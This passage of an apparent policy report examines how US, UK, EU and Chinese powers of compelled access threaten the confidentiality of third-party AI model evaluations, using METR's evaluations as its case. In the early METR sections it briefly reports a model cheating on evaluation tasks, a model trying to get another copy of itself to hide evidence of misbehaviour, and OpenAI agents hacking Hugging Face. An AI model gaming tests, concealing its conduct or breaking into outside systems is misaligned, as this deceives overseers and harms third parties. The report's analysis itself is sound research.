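# Confidentiality of third-party AI model evaluations when governments can compel access to data

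## What outside evaluators learn and what they promise

In a third-party evaluation, an organisation separate from the developer tests an AI model or audits the safety and security practices around it. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, use these evaluations to look for dangerous capabilities before release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks them to give evaluators appropriate access. Evaluators need information that developers keep from competitors and the public, so the two sides sign a confidentiality agreement. Evaluators also have secrets, chiefly their test questions, which lose much of their value once a developer has seen them, so each side relies on the other's promise. But many governments can order a firm to hand over information, and a private contract does not bind a government.

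The developer builds and owns the model, and the outside evaluator tests it. The host is the company whose computers run the evaluation. It is often a cloud provider, and it may store the records without reading them. The government has a power of compelled access, meaning that it can legally make a person or firm hand over information or help obtain it. Several governments may have that power over the same records, since the developer, evaluator and host can be in different countries. Whether a government can order a firm to produce a record usually depends on whether the firm has custody of it, meaning possession or practical control.

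### One evaluation, from contract to report

In June 2026 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR worked under what it calls a standard non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication (METR, 2026). METR had accepted the same terms for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for this work, though developers provide access and free usage.

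OpenAI then gave METR access through an API, an interface through which outside software sends requests to a model on the provider's machines. METR could query the final model, a "railfree" version (judging by its name, one without the usual safeguards) and a version that showed its raw chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes while working out an answer and that ordinary users do not see. OpenAI also sent a set-up guide for its coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire. The questionnaire came from an earlier exercise, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR therefore holds sensitive material from companies that compete directly with each other.

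The testing produced prompts, transcripts and scores. METR ran the model on a suite of software tasks to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. OpenAI also shared benchmark results and accounts of internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

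METR does not publish a list of who holds which records after such an exercise, so the last column below is inferred from where each record must be held for the work to go ahead.

| Stage | What the parties create or share | Who has custody |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The NDA and related correspondence | Developer and evaluator |
| Access | API keys, set-up guides | Evaluator; the developer can revoke the keys |
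| Testing | Prompts, test tasks, transcripts, hidden reasoning | Evaluator and its host; also the developer, if it logs API traffic |
| Background | Architecture and training details, incident records, questionnaire answers | Developer; also the evaluator, so far as it keeps copies or notes |
| Analysis | Scores, working notes, draft findings | Evaluator and its host; the developer once it reviews the draft |
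| Publication | The public text and the passages cut from it | Everyone has the former; evaluator and developer keep the latter |

In a post on two security incidents, METR (2026) sorts its data into four tiers by sensitivity. The lower two cover published material and results from public models. The third covers outputs from private models, hidden reasoning and the keys that give access to either. The top tier covers architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

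A government with access to the files behind a public report could read the passages cut before publication. After METR's report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR said the organisation had redacted details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He added that the cuts did not affect the conclusions. Redactions can be much more extensive. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers for a review that appeared in November 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying "We redacted a lot", both because the material was commercially sensitive and because it could give others a roadmap for going faster.

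Who holds the records also depends on how the developer chooses to share them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) recounts that two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises after OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. When evaluators work on site, the developer can keep the records while the evaluators leave with notes and memories. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR received substitute codenames for the unreleased models in the Anthropic review. Nobody could therefore obtain the internal names from METR's files.

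An evaluator's internal rules offer less protection against compelled access. Under METR's confidentiality policy, only the researchers on a given evaluation can generate and see the model's outputs, and they refer to the model by an animal codename (METR, 2026). These rules reduce the number of people who could disclose information, but the organisation still holds the same data, and a government would normally address its order to the organisation.

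### Three depths of access

Deeper access lets an evaluator learn more about the model itself. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

An evaluator with black-box access sends prompts and reads outputs. This is enough to test, for example, whether the model can complete a given cyberattack exercise with its safeguards off. A success shows that it can, but a failure is inconclusive because another prompt might have worked.

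Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, or the ability to train it further on the evaluator's own data. An evaluator can then estimate how likely a harmful answer is even if it did not appear in a few dozen samples, or test whether a little extra training brings out an ability the model had not shown. The probabilities can also reveal trade secrets, because an analyst can use them to infer the model's size and parts of its architecture.

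White-box access lets an evaluator examine all of a model's internals, including its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The evaluator can then test whether the model's internal activity shows a signal associated with lying when it makes a claim. This access also carries the greatest risk that someone reconstructs parts of the model. But the evaluator need not hold the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can offer white-box tools through an API or on site while keeping the weights on its own servers.

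Depth of access is therefore a poor guide to the sensitivity of an evaluator's files. Experts disagree on where to place hidden reasoning. Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a 2026 study by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert for the Royal United Services Institute in London, uses the same three levels but puts raw chain of thought in the grey-box tier. A developer can also give documents with a full account of its training data or safety incidents to an evaluator that has only black-box access.

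### Secrets on both sides

Evaluators guard their test sets because a model trained on the questions may score well from memory rather than ability. They also guard questions about cyberattacks or other security matters because the questions themselves may be dangerous. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that current practice protects developers far better than it protects evaluators. A developer that runs the API can in principle log every question, so the makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and withheld their fully private set. Some developers offer customers zero data retention, a promise not to store what passes through the API, but Bucknall and colleagues doubted that an evaluator could verify it.

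Their paper gives the problem a precise form. Let M be the model owner and E the evaluator, with I_M and I_E the sets of information known to each. Information here includes facts, procedures, access to models and datasets, and assurances about any of these. Each party has a private set, P_M ⊂ I_M and P_E ⊂ I_E, that it wants to keep from the other, so that privacy holds when

P_M ∩ I_E = ∅ and P_E ∩ I_M = ∅.

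Each party also has a required set, which contains the things the other party knows that the evaluation may call for (R_E ⊂ I_M for the evaluator and R_M ⊂ I_E for the owner). A privacy problem exists if the evaluator needs something the owner wants to keep private (P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅), or if the owner needs something the evaluator wants to keep private (P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅). A mutual privacy problem exists when both conditions hold. (The paper swaps the parties when it explains P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ in words; the reading here follows the symbols.)

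Architecture details clearly belong to P_M ∩ R_E. The other intersection is less obvious because a developer does not directly need the test questions. The developer does need assurance that the evaluator stays within the agreed bounds and keeps its systems secure. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator work, which exposes the questions.

Bucknall and colleagues stop at two parties. The extension to a government, G, is not theirs; it is introduced here to fit the question of compelled access. Let H be the evaluator's host, and let C_M, C_E and C_H be the information that G can compel, in readable form, from the developer, the evaluator and the host. What G can come to know is then

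K_G = I_G ∪ C_M ∪ C_E ∪ C_H.

Each government has its own K_G. If S_M and S_E are the things that the developer and evaluator want to keep from a government, their secrets are safe from it only when neither set overlaps with its K_G. The evaluation adds whatever is in C_E or C_H but not in C_M or I_G. That may be nothing if the government could have gotten the same records from the developer, or a great deal if it has power over the evaluator or its host but not over the developer.

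Some remedies change in value when a government can compel access to data. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees the whole evaluation and tells each side only what it needs to know. This would ease the problem between M and E but would also create one more holder of readable records for a government to approach. A host that stores only encrypted data and has no key adds little to K_G.

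### What a confidentiality promise is worth

An NDA lets the developer's information into I_E on the evaluator's promise to share it only within an agreed group. Nearly all such agreements contain a legal-disclosure exception, which lets a party reveal confidential information when the law requires it. The exception usually requires the party that receives a demand to warn the other promptly, where the law allows, so that the other can contest it, and to disclose no more than the demand covers. A secrecy order forbids the recipient to tell anyone about the demand, which removes the warning and most of the practical protection. Leaving the exception out would not help much, because courts do not generally accept a private contract as a reason to disobey a valid order. The evaluator would then have to choose between breaching the contract and breaking the law.

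Confidential information can also get out through a broken promise, a leak or a theft, and the differences matter for choosing a remedy. A broken promise is a deliberate disclosure that the agreement forbids, as when an employee passes a release date to a competitor. A leak is an accidental disclosure. METR came close to one in May 2026, when it exposed a query tool through a public website and a bug made unpublished evaluation data reachable, including some from sensitive models. METR found no sign that attackers had obtained any of it. In a theft, an outsider takes something the holder tried to guard. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR key for public models and used up about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In a compelled disclosure, the evaluator knowingly hands over the material under an order, which does not breach the agreement if it contains the usual exception for legally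 required disclosures.

Security studies tend to leave out the case where a state obtains an evaluator's records by lawful order. Hurel and colleagues, who drew on 39 experts, sort the risks of third-party access into seven categories, which include model theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after it is needed. They treat state-sponsored actors as intruders throughout, and none of their categories covers lawful orders.

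A promise is credible when the party making it is willing and able to keep it. Evaluators have a strong reason to be willing. Developers grant them access voluntarily and can withdraw it without penalty, so an evaluator that disclosed confidential information would probably lose the access its work depends on. Developers' willingness to keep their own promises is less certain. OpenAI and METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the GPT-5.6 Sol report for confidential material and leave the conclusions alone, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI kept the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

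An evaluator that intends to keep records confidential may still be unable to. Careful security helps it prevent leaks and thefts but gives it no right to refuse a valid order. Wherever a government can compel access to the records, the evaluator cannot guarantee that nobody outside the group will ever see them. It can promise to disclose nothing unless the law requires it, and to give warning where the law permits. How much protection this narrower promise offers depends on which governments have power over the evaluator and its host, and on what terms.

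## Laws that let governments demand information

In the United States, a prosecutor, a regulator or a congressional committee can order an outside evaluator to hand over its files without first getting a judge's approval. These powers apply to anyone who has relevant records. Most surveillance laws apply only to companies that carry or store communications, which usually means the evaluator's hosting provider rather than the evaluator. Some newer rules apply only to AI developers. Chinese law makes fewer such distinctions, since its best-known duty to cooperate applies to every organisation and citizen.

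### Subpoenas to anyone with relevant records

A subpoena is an order to testify or to hand over documents. In US federal criminal investigations, prosecutors issue subpoenas on behalf of a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges. Under Rule 17 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, the court clerk gives the prosecutor a signed blank form, so no judge reviews the demand in advance. US courts apply these subpoenas to records abroad if the recipient controls them. A recipient can ask a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena if compliance would be "unreasonable or oppressive". But under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), a challenge on relevance succeeds only if there is no reasonable possibility that the material will yield information relevant to the investigation.

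Grand jury secrecy rules bind jurors, prosecutors and court staff but not witnesses, so an evaluator could usually warn the developer that a grand jury had demanded information. The legal-disclosure exception in the evaluator's contract would normally require this warning. The developer could then ask the court to protect its trade secrets.

Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas without a court's approval, under the rules of the House and Senate. The recipient has fewer ways to resist because the Supreme Court held in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) that courts may not block a subpoena that serves a legitimate legislative purpose. The recipient can raise objections with the committee, or refuse to comply and defend itself if Congress pursues it for contempt, which is a crime. A committee normally cannot forbid the recipient to talk about the demand. But the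 committee can publish what it receives, so its subpoena may pose a greater risk to a developer than one from a grand jury.

Many regulators have subpoena powers of their own. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), courts have enforced such demands if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The most important agency for AI evaluators is currently the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

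The FTC's main tool is the civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena under section 20 of the FTC Act. The FTC can send one to any person or legal entity it has reason to believe may have relevant documents or information, even if it does not suspect the recipient of wrongdoing. The demand can require documents, physical objects, written answers and testimony, and it must state the conduct under investigation and the law that applies to it. The FTC does not need court approval to issue one, and the section does not provide for a secrecy order.

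Section 6(b) of the same Act lets the FTC order companies to file special reports, even when it does not suspect a violation. Hunton's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026) describes orders the FTC sent to nine companies in October 2026. Recipients had 45 days to answer and could petition to limit or quash the order. The orders defined "document" to include employees' chats, personal devices and content in AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The same definition in another order could cover an evaluator's conversations with an AI assistant about the model under test. In an earlier section 6(b) order on AI chatbots, the FTC asked how companies monitor for negative impacts before and after deployment, which is close to asking for evaluation results. A non-profit evaluator has a better argument against a section 6(b) order than against a civil investigative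 demand. Section 6(b) covers persons and corporations in commerce, and the Act defines a corporation as one that works for its own or its members' profit.

### The FTC inquiry into AI laboratories

The FTC opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The inquiry also covers METR, as Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*. It began before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*.

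On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. They covered documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. A person familiar with the inquiry said that demands to third-party AI organisations would follow (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies, whom its spokesperson did not name (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). By early November the FTC had announced no legal action against either developer (Infobae, *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*, 2026).

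METR's files would be useful to such an inquiry. To review Anthropic, METR worked with the company's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and read a private version of its risk report, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR was therefore still receiving confidential data after the FTC had confirmed the inquiry. The FTC could ask Anthropic for the same data, but METR's working notes and its comparisons between companies exist only at METR, apart from any drafts that a developer has reviewed. An evaluator in this position cannot safely delete its files, because section 1519 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to destroy records with intent to obstruct a federal investigation.

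The nearest precedent for a non-profit evaluator is the FTC's dispute with Media Matters, a non-profit that monitors the media. The FTC sent it a demand in May 2025 during an antitrust investigation into alleged advertising boycotts. Under the FTC's rules, a recipient first takes its objections to the Commission itself. Media Matters argued in its *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the demand was too broad, that compliance could violate its constitutional rights, and that the FTC cannot bring enforcement actions against non-profits. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, who also leads the AI inquiry, rejected the petition in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which assesses news sites for disinformation, received a demand on the same day. It objected that the 29 document requests covered all of its operations for more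 than seven years and that the FTC had not explained what it was investigating.

A recipient can also refuse to comply. The FTC must then ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the recipient can contest it there. According to *Blocking Their Own Shot*, an analysis by the law firm BCLP, the FTC suggested in the Media Matters litigation that disputes over scope and validity belong in an enforcement action. Media Matters instead sued first and won a preliminary injunction. In April 2026, an FTC lawyer asked a three-judge appeals panel to reinstate the demand, PYMNTS reported.

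METR could make only part of this argument. The injunction rested on evidence that the FTC was retaliating against Media Matters for its journalism, and METR would need similar evidence. METR's non-profit status is a weak objection, because section 20 lets the FTC demand information from any person who may have it. The FTC could use METR's records in an investigation of Anthropic or OpenAI even if it had no power to bring a case against METR.

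### Demands on cloud and communications companies

A government that wants an evaluator's records can also demand them from the cloud provider that stores them. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs such demands. Investigators generally get a warrant for the contents of a customer's files or messages, which requires a judge to find probable cause that they contain evidence of a crime. They can get basic account records, such as the customer's name and payment details, with a subpoena. A court can also forbid the provider to tell the customer, in which case the evaluator may never learn of the demand and cannot contest it or warn the developer. Under Justice Department guidance from 2017, prosecutors should approach a business customer directly when this is practical and would not compromise the investigation, but the guidance does not give the customer a legal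 right to this.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider that receives such a demand must disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Congress passed the Act while the Supreme Court was considering a case in which Microsoft had refused to produce emails from its data centre in Dublin and had won on appeal in 2016. The Act did not remove the need for a warrant. It also gave providers a new ground of objection, but only if the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States, and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. A company hosting a US evaluator's data therefore cannot use this objection.

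These rules apply to companies that let users send and receive communications or that offer computer storage or processing to the public. A cloud host clearly qualifies, and a developer that sells access to a model through an API arguably does too. An evaluator that only uses such services does not qualify, so the government would need a subpoena or an ordinary search warrant to obtain data from it.

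National security letters are narrower still in what they can obtain. Under section 2709 of the federal criminal code, the FBI can demand a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records from a communications provider without going to court. A senior official must certify that the records are relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. Other statutes allow similar demands to banks and credit agencies. The FBI can forbid the recipient to disclose the letter if it certifies that disclosure could cause certain harms, such as endangering national security. The recipient may still consult a lawyer and can ask a court to review both the demand and the secrecy requirement. With a letter to a cloud host, the FBI could learn who pays for an evaluator's account but could not obtain a transcript.

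Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) covers the contents of communications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit procedures for choosing targets and handling data to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which can approve them for up to a year. The government can then direct communications providers to help it target non-Americans abroad without a separate court order for each target. The directive also requires secrecy. A provider can challenge the directive before the same court, which can hold the provider in contempt if it disobeys an order to comply.

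The US government may not target Americans or anyone in the United States under section 702. It can still collect their communications with a foreign target, which EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026) describes as "incidental" capture. METR therefore could not be a target, but a British evaluator could be if the US government expected to obtain foreign intelligence. The UK's AI Security Institute would qualify as a target more easily than a private firm, since FISA's definition of a foreign power includes any part of a foreign government. In 2024, Congress widened the definition of a provider to include other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The scope of this definition is uncertain, but it might cover an evaluator that ran its own servers and offered a service to others.

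Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027. Congress had not renewed it by late November. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, Senator Mark Warner thought renewal that year was possible only as part of a larger bill, while Senator Dick Durbin doubted it could pass at all. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that the administration wanted Section 702 renewed before the new Democratic majority took office, because that majority would probably impose stronger warrant requirements.

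Some commentators have suggested that providers might now refuse to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service points out that the transition rules keep existing directives and their liability protections in force, and that the surveillance court upheld directives under an expired predecessor law in 2008. If Congress does nothing, once the current orders expire, agencies will generally need an order for each target and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

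The United Kingdom's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 also focuses on telecommunications operators. It defines these to include companies that help people create, manage or store communications, so it covers cloud providers, and it can apply to foreign companies that serve people in Britain. A technical capability notice orders an operator to maintain the ability to carry out warrants, which can include removing encryption that the operator itself applied. The authorities still need a warrant or other authorisation to obtain data. A minister issues the notice with the approval of a judicial commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance. The recipient needs permission to reveal that the notice exists, but it can ask the minister to review the notice, as Apple's later dispute with the government shows.

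A British evaluator is more likely to face a production order under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. The Act's "special procedure material" includes business records that the holder has undertaken to keep in confidence, such as files under an NDA. Police generally cannot seize this material with an ordinary search warrant and must ask a judge for an order, usually at a hearing where the holder can object. Here a confidentiality promise changes the legal procedure, but a judge can still order disclosure.

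### Powers over developers

The US Defense Production Act is a Cold War law that gives the president influence over industry for national defence. Section 705 lets the president use regulations, subpoenas or other means to obtain information and reports from "any person", inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony. The information must be necessary or appropriate to administer the Act, which can include studying the country's industrial capacity. The government must first define the scope of the inquiry and establish that no federal agency already has adequate data. It does not need a court's approval to demand information, but it does need a court order to compel a recipient that refuses. Refusal can also be a crime. The section restricts what the government may publish, but it does not expressly forbid the recipient from discussing the demand.

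President Biden applied the Defense Production Act to AI in an executive order of October 2023. The order required companies that were developing or planning to develop models above a computing threshold, initially 10²⁶ operations in training, to report their training activities, who possessed the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Act to compel such reports. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reporting in September 2024 but never finalized it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

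Critics argued that a law about defence production could not support routine reporting on commercial AI. The government argued that it needed to know whether industry could supply safe and reliable models for national defence, and what adversaries could do with them. No court ruled on the question before Biden's reporting duty was revoked. That duty applied to developers, so it covered an outside evaluator's findings only when the developer had them. But section 705 applies to "any person", and a future president could try to use it to question evaluators directly.

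In October 2026 the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Ferguson co-chairs, announced an industry-wide mandate to report safety incidents immediately. An announcement does not have the force of a subpoena, so the government would need to act under a statute such as the FTC Act or the Defense Production Act to punish a company that ignored it.

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model (the "developer" in this report) for the technical documentation the Act requires and any further information it needs to assess compliance. For models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones, the documentation includes evaluation results and a description of any external adversarial testing. The Commission can therefore request an outside evaluator's report from the developer's files, and perhaps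 the transcripts too if it needs them to assess compliance. Article 91 does not apply to the evaluator or the host.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model directly if the provider's documents are insufficient or if the office is investigating systemic risks. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, "including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. These experts could include an organisation that normally tests models under an NDA. Its access would then rest on the Commission's legal powers, and its findings would go to the Commission. Article 78 places confidentiality duties on the Commission and its experts.

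The Commission does not need a judge's approval for a request under either article, and neither article provides for a secrecy order. The request must state its legal basis and purpose. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, and can probably also challenge a request that has binding legal effects. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission made its first binding requests that month.

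### Demands for the model itself

Ordinary US subpoena powers clearly cover records about a model, such as test reports, transcripts and correspondence, but whether the government can compel a developer to submit the model itself for testing is disputed. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck argues that existing national security statutes offer "no obvious basis for compelled model submission". The June 2026 executive order relies on voluntary participation and expressly rules out a licensing requirement.

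Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows inspection of "property", and a government lawyer could argue that this includes model weights. Another part of the Act lets the president require companies to accept certain defence contracts, and the lawyer could argue that a developer must supply access to its model under such a contract. A developer would reply that an inspection power tied to the administration of the Act does not authorise the government to take or run a commercial product. A subpoena for model weights could also be disputed, because a weights file is electronic data but does not record facts in the way that an email or a test report does.

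Europe's legal basis is clearer because Article 92 expressly provides for access to the model. But the article does not mention weights, and the Commission could do much of its testing without holding them.

An evaluator that tests a model through an API does not hold its weights, so a government that wanted the model itself would normally have to go to the developer. The government could demand the evaluator's access key, but the developer could revoke that key.

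### China's duties to cooperate

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to protect any secrets of that work they learn. This duty to protect secrets works like a permanent secrecy order. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request cooperation, and the law does not require a court to approve the request. People can complain about officials who exceed their powers, but the law does not give recipients a hearing before an independent court to contest a request.

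In a 2020 advisory for businesses, the US Department of Homeland Security interpreted the duty to cooperate as open-ended. It concluded that Chinese companies with data centres at home or abroad might have to share data secretly with the government, even where local law forbids it. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, quotes the advisory and describes the duty as a standing obligation. Intelligence agencies can therefore obtain a firm's data later even if they never asked the firm to collect it.

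Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, reads Article 7 more cautiously. According to Cory, he thinks it is far from clear that the article was meant to make people actively gather information. The wording offers some support for this reading, since Article 7 appears among the law's general principles and the phrase "in accordance with law" suggests that agencies need some further legal basis for a particular demand. If the article is mainly defensive, citizens and firms must help the state investigate threats such as foreign espionage but need not spy on their customers. Cory accepts that Daum may be right but argues that the limits matter little in practice, because no independent Chinese court can constrain the state's access and no transparency rule would reveal it.

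The dispute matters less for an evaluator's records, because Daum's doubt concerns active intelligence gathering. A firm that already has the records would only need to hand them over, and other Chinese laws cover that more directly. Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations and individuals to cooperate when police or state security bodies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The authorities must complete "strict" approval procedures, but the article does not require a judge's approval. A firm that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan.

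The Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to give the same authorities technical support and assistance. The term "network operator" covers network owners and managers as well as service providers, so a developer, a host and an evaluator with its own systems could all qualify. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI. According to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the article calls for stronger risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision. Under separate rules, providers of generative AI services must also file with the local internet regulator, so the authorities may already have some information about a model before they ask for more.

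Article 36 of the Data Security Law, by contrast, bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Cory notes that the ban applies whether or not the data is sensitive, and that violations can bring fines of up to 5 million yuan. A US evaluator that kept records in China could face a US subpoena for them and a Chinese ban on handing them over. Chinese authorities would have much less leverage over an evaluator with no staff, assets or host in China.

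### One transcript in Ireland

Suppose an evaluator in California tests a US developer's model through an API and stores the transcript with a US cloud company, whose Irish subsidiary runs the data centre in Dublin. The developer sells the model in the EU. Assume at first that it keeps no log of the test, so the transcript is in the evaluator's custody and on the host's servers.

The US government has the most options. It can demand the transcript from the evaluator with a grand jury subpoena, a congressional subpoena or, in a consumer protection case, an FTC demand. Storing the transcript in Ireland does not prevent this because the evaluator controls it. A prosecutor with a warrant could instead go to the cloud company. The CLOUD Act would require the company to produce the transcript if it controls the data in Dublin, and the evaluator might never find out. The FBI could use a national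 security letter to learn who owns the account. The government could not use Section 702 against the evaluator because it is a US organisation.

Ireland can use its own criminal procedure against the cloud company's Irish subsidiary. Since August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has also allowed authorities in most other member states to send production orders directly to service providers in criminal cases. An order for contents needs a judge's approval and, in general, an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Authorities should normally address the customer that controls the data before its cloud provider. The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids US providers to give the contents of communications to a foreign government unless that country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. An EU state could therefore order the company to hand over data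 that US law forbids it to disclose. Authorities usually avoid this conflict by formally asking the US government for legal assistance.

The European Commission could not use Article 91 to get this transcript from the evaluator or the cloud company. It could ask the developer, but the developer does not have it. If the developer had logged the test, the Commission could request that log wherever the data centre was, because the developer's duties come from selling the model in the EU.

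British authorities could treat the cloud company as a telecommunications operator if it serves customers in Britain. But the US–UK data-sharing agreement does not let them target a US organisation, so they too would normally have to ask the US government for help. China would have no obvious party to demand the file from unless the evaluator or cloud company operated there. If the evaluator used a Chinese cloud company, the broader interpretation of Chinese law would let China demand the file even if it were stored in a data centre in Ireland.

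The US government can compel either the evaluator (C_E) or the hosting provider (C_H) to hand over the transcript. Ireland can compel only the hosting provider, subject to the conflict with US law. The Commission cannot compel either of them, and it can get the transcript from the developer (C_M) only if the developer keeps a copy. The evaluation therefore gives the US government access to a record that it could not have obtained from the developer, but adds nothing to what the Commission can compel under the AI Act.

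The result would be different if a British organisation ran the same test and stored the transcript in the same place. The US government could potentially use section 702 to obtain the transcript from the cloud company while the existing orders last, provided it was seeking foreign intelligence. British police could ask a judge to order the evaluator to produce the transcript.

### The powers compared

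The table covers the usual case for each power. "Host" means a cloud or communications provider.

| Power | Who can receive it | What it can obtain | Court approval first? | Secrecy for the recipient | Main way to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US grand jury subpoena | Evaluator, developer, host | Documents and testimony; a host's customer files generally need a warrant | No | Usually none for witnesses; a court can silence a host | Ask a court to quash or narrow it |
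| US congressional subpoena | Evaluator, developer, host | Documents and testimony | No | Usually none | Object to the committee, or refuse and contest contempt |
| FTC civil investigative demand | Evaluator, developer, host | Documents, objects, written answers, testimony | No | None in the section | Petition the FTC, then contest enforcement in court |
| FTC section 6(b) order | Developer, host; doubtful for a non-profit evaluator | Special reports and supporting documents | No | None in the section | Petition the FTC, then contest enforcement in court |
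| US warrant with CLOUD Act reach | Host; arguably a developer with a public API | Contents and account records, including data abroad | Yes | A court can order it | Ask the court to quash or modify it |
| US national security letter | Host; arguably a developer with a public API | Basic account and billing records | No | Yes, if the FBI certifies a risk of harm | Seek court review |
| FISA section 702 directive | Host; possibly others with access to communications equipment | Communications of non-Americans abroad | Yearly approval of procedures, not of each target | Yes | Challenge it in the surveillance court |
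| US Defense Production Act, section 705 | Any person; in 2023–24, developers | Information, reports, records, inspection, testimony | No | None stated | Contest enforcement in court |
| UK technical capability notice | Host or other telecommunications operator | The ability to carry out warrants, not the records themselves | A judicial commissioner approves it | Yes | Ask the minister for a review |
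| UK police production order | Evaluator, developer, host | Confidential business records | Yes | Varies | Object at the hearing |
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | Developer | Model documentation and other compliance information | No | None stated | Challenge it in the EU courts |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Developer | Access to the model, including source code | No | None stated | Challenge it in the EU courts |
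| China, National Intelligence Law | Any organisation or citizen | Support and cooperation; the extent is disputed | No | Yes | Complain to the authorities; no independent court |
| China, Data Security Law, Article 35 | Any organisation or individual with the data | Data for national security or criminal cases | No; internal approval | Not stated in the article | No independent court |
| China, Cybersecurity Law | Network operators, which can include all three | Technical support and assistance | No | Not stated in the duty | No independent court |

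## The case for contracts and good security

Most of the US powers in the table above apply to accountants, consultants and software testers as much as to AI evaluators. None of them can refuse a valid order, yet companies hire them anyway. The case for ordinary confidentiality arrangements is that evaluators can work on the same terms, because a careful contract, good security and a small store of records keep the remaining risk low enough for developers to share what evaluators need.

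### The comparison with auditors, buyers and penetration testers

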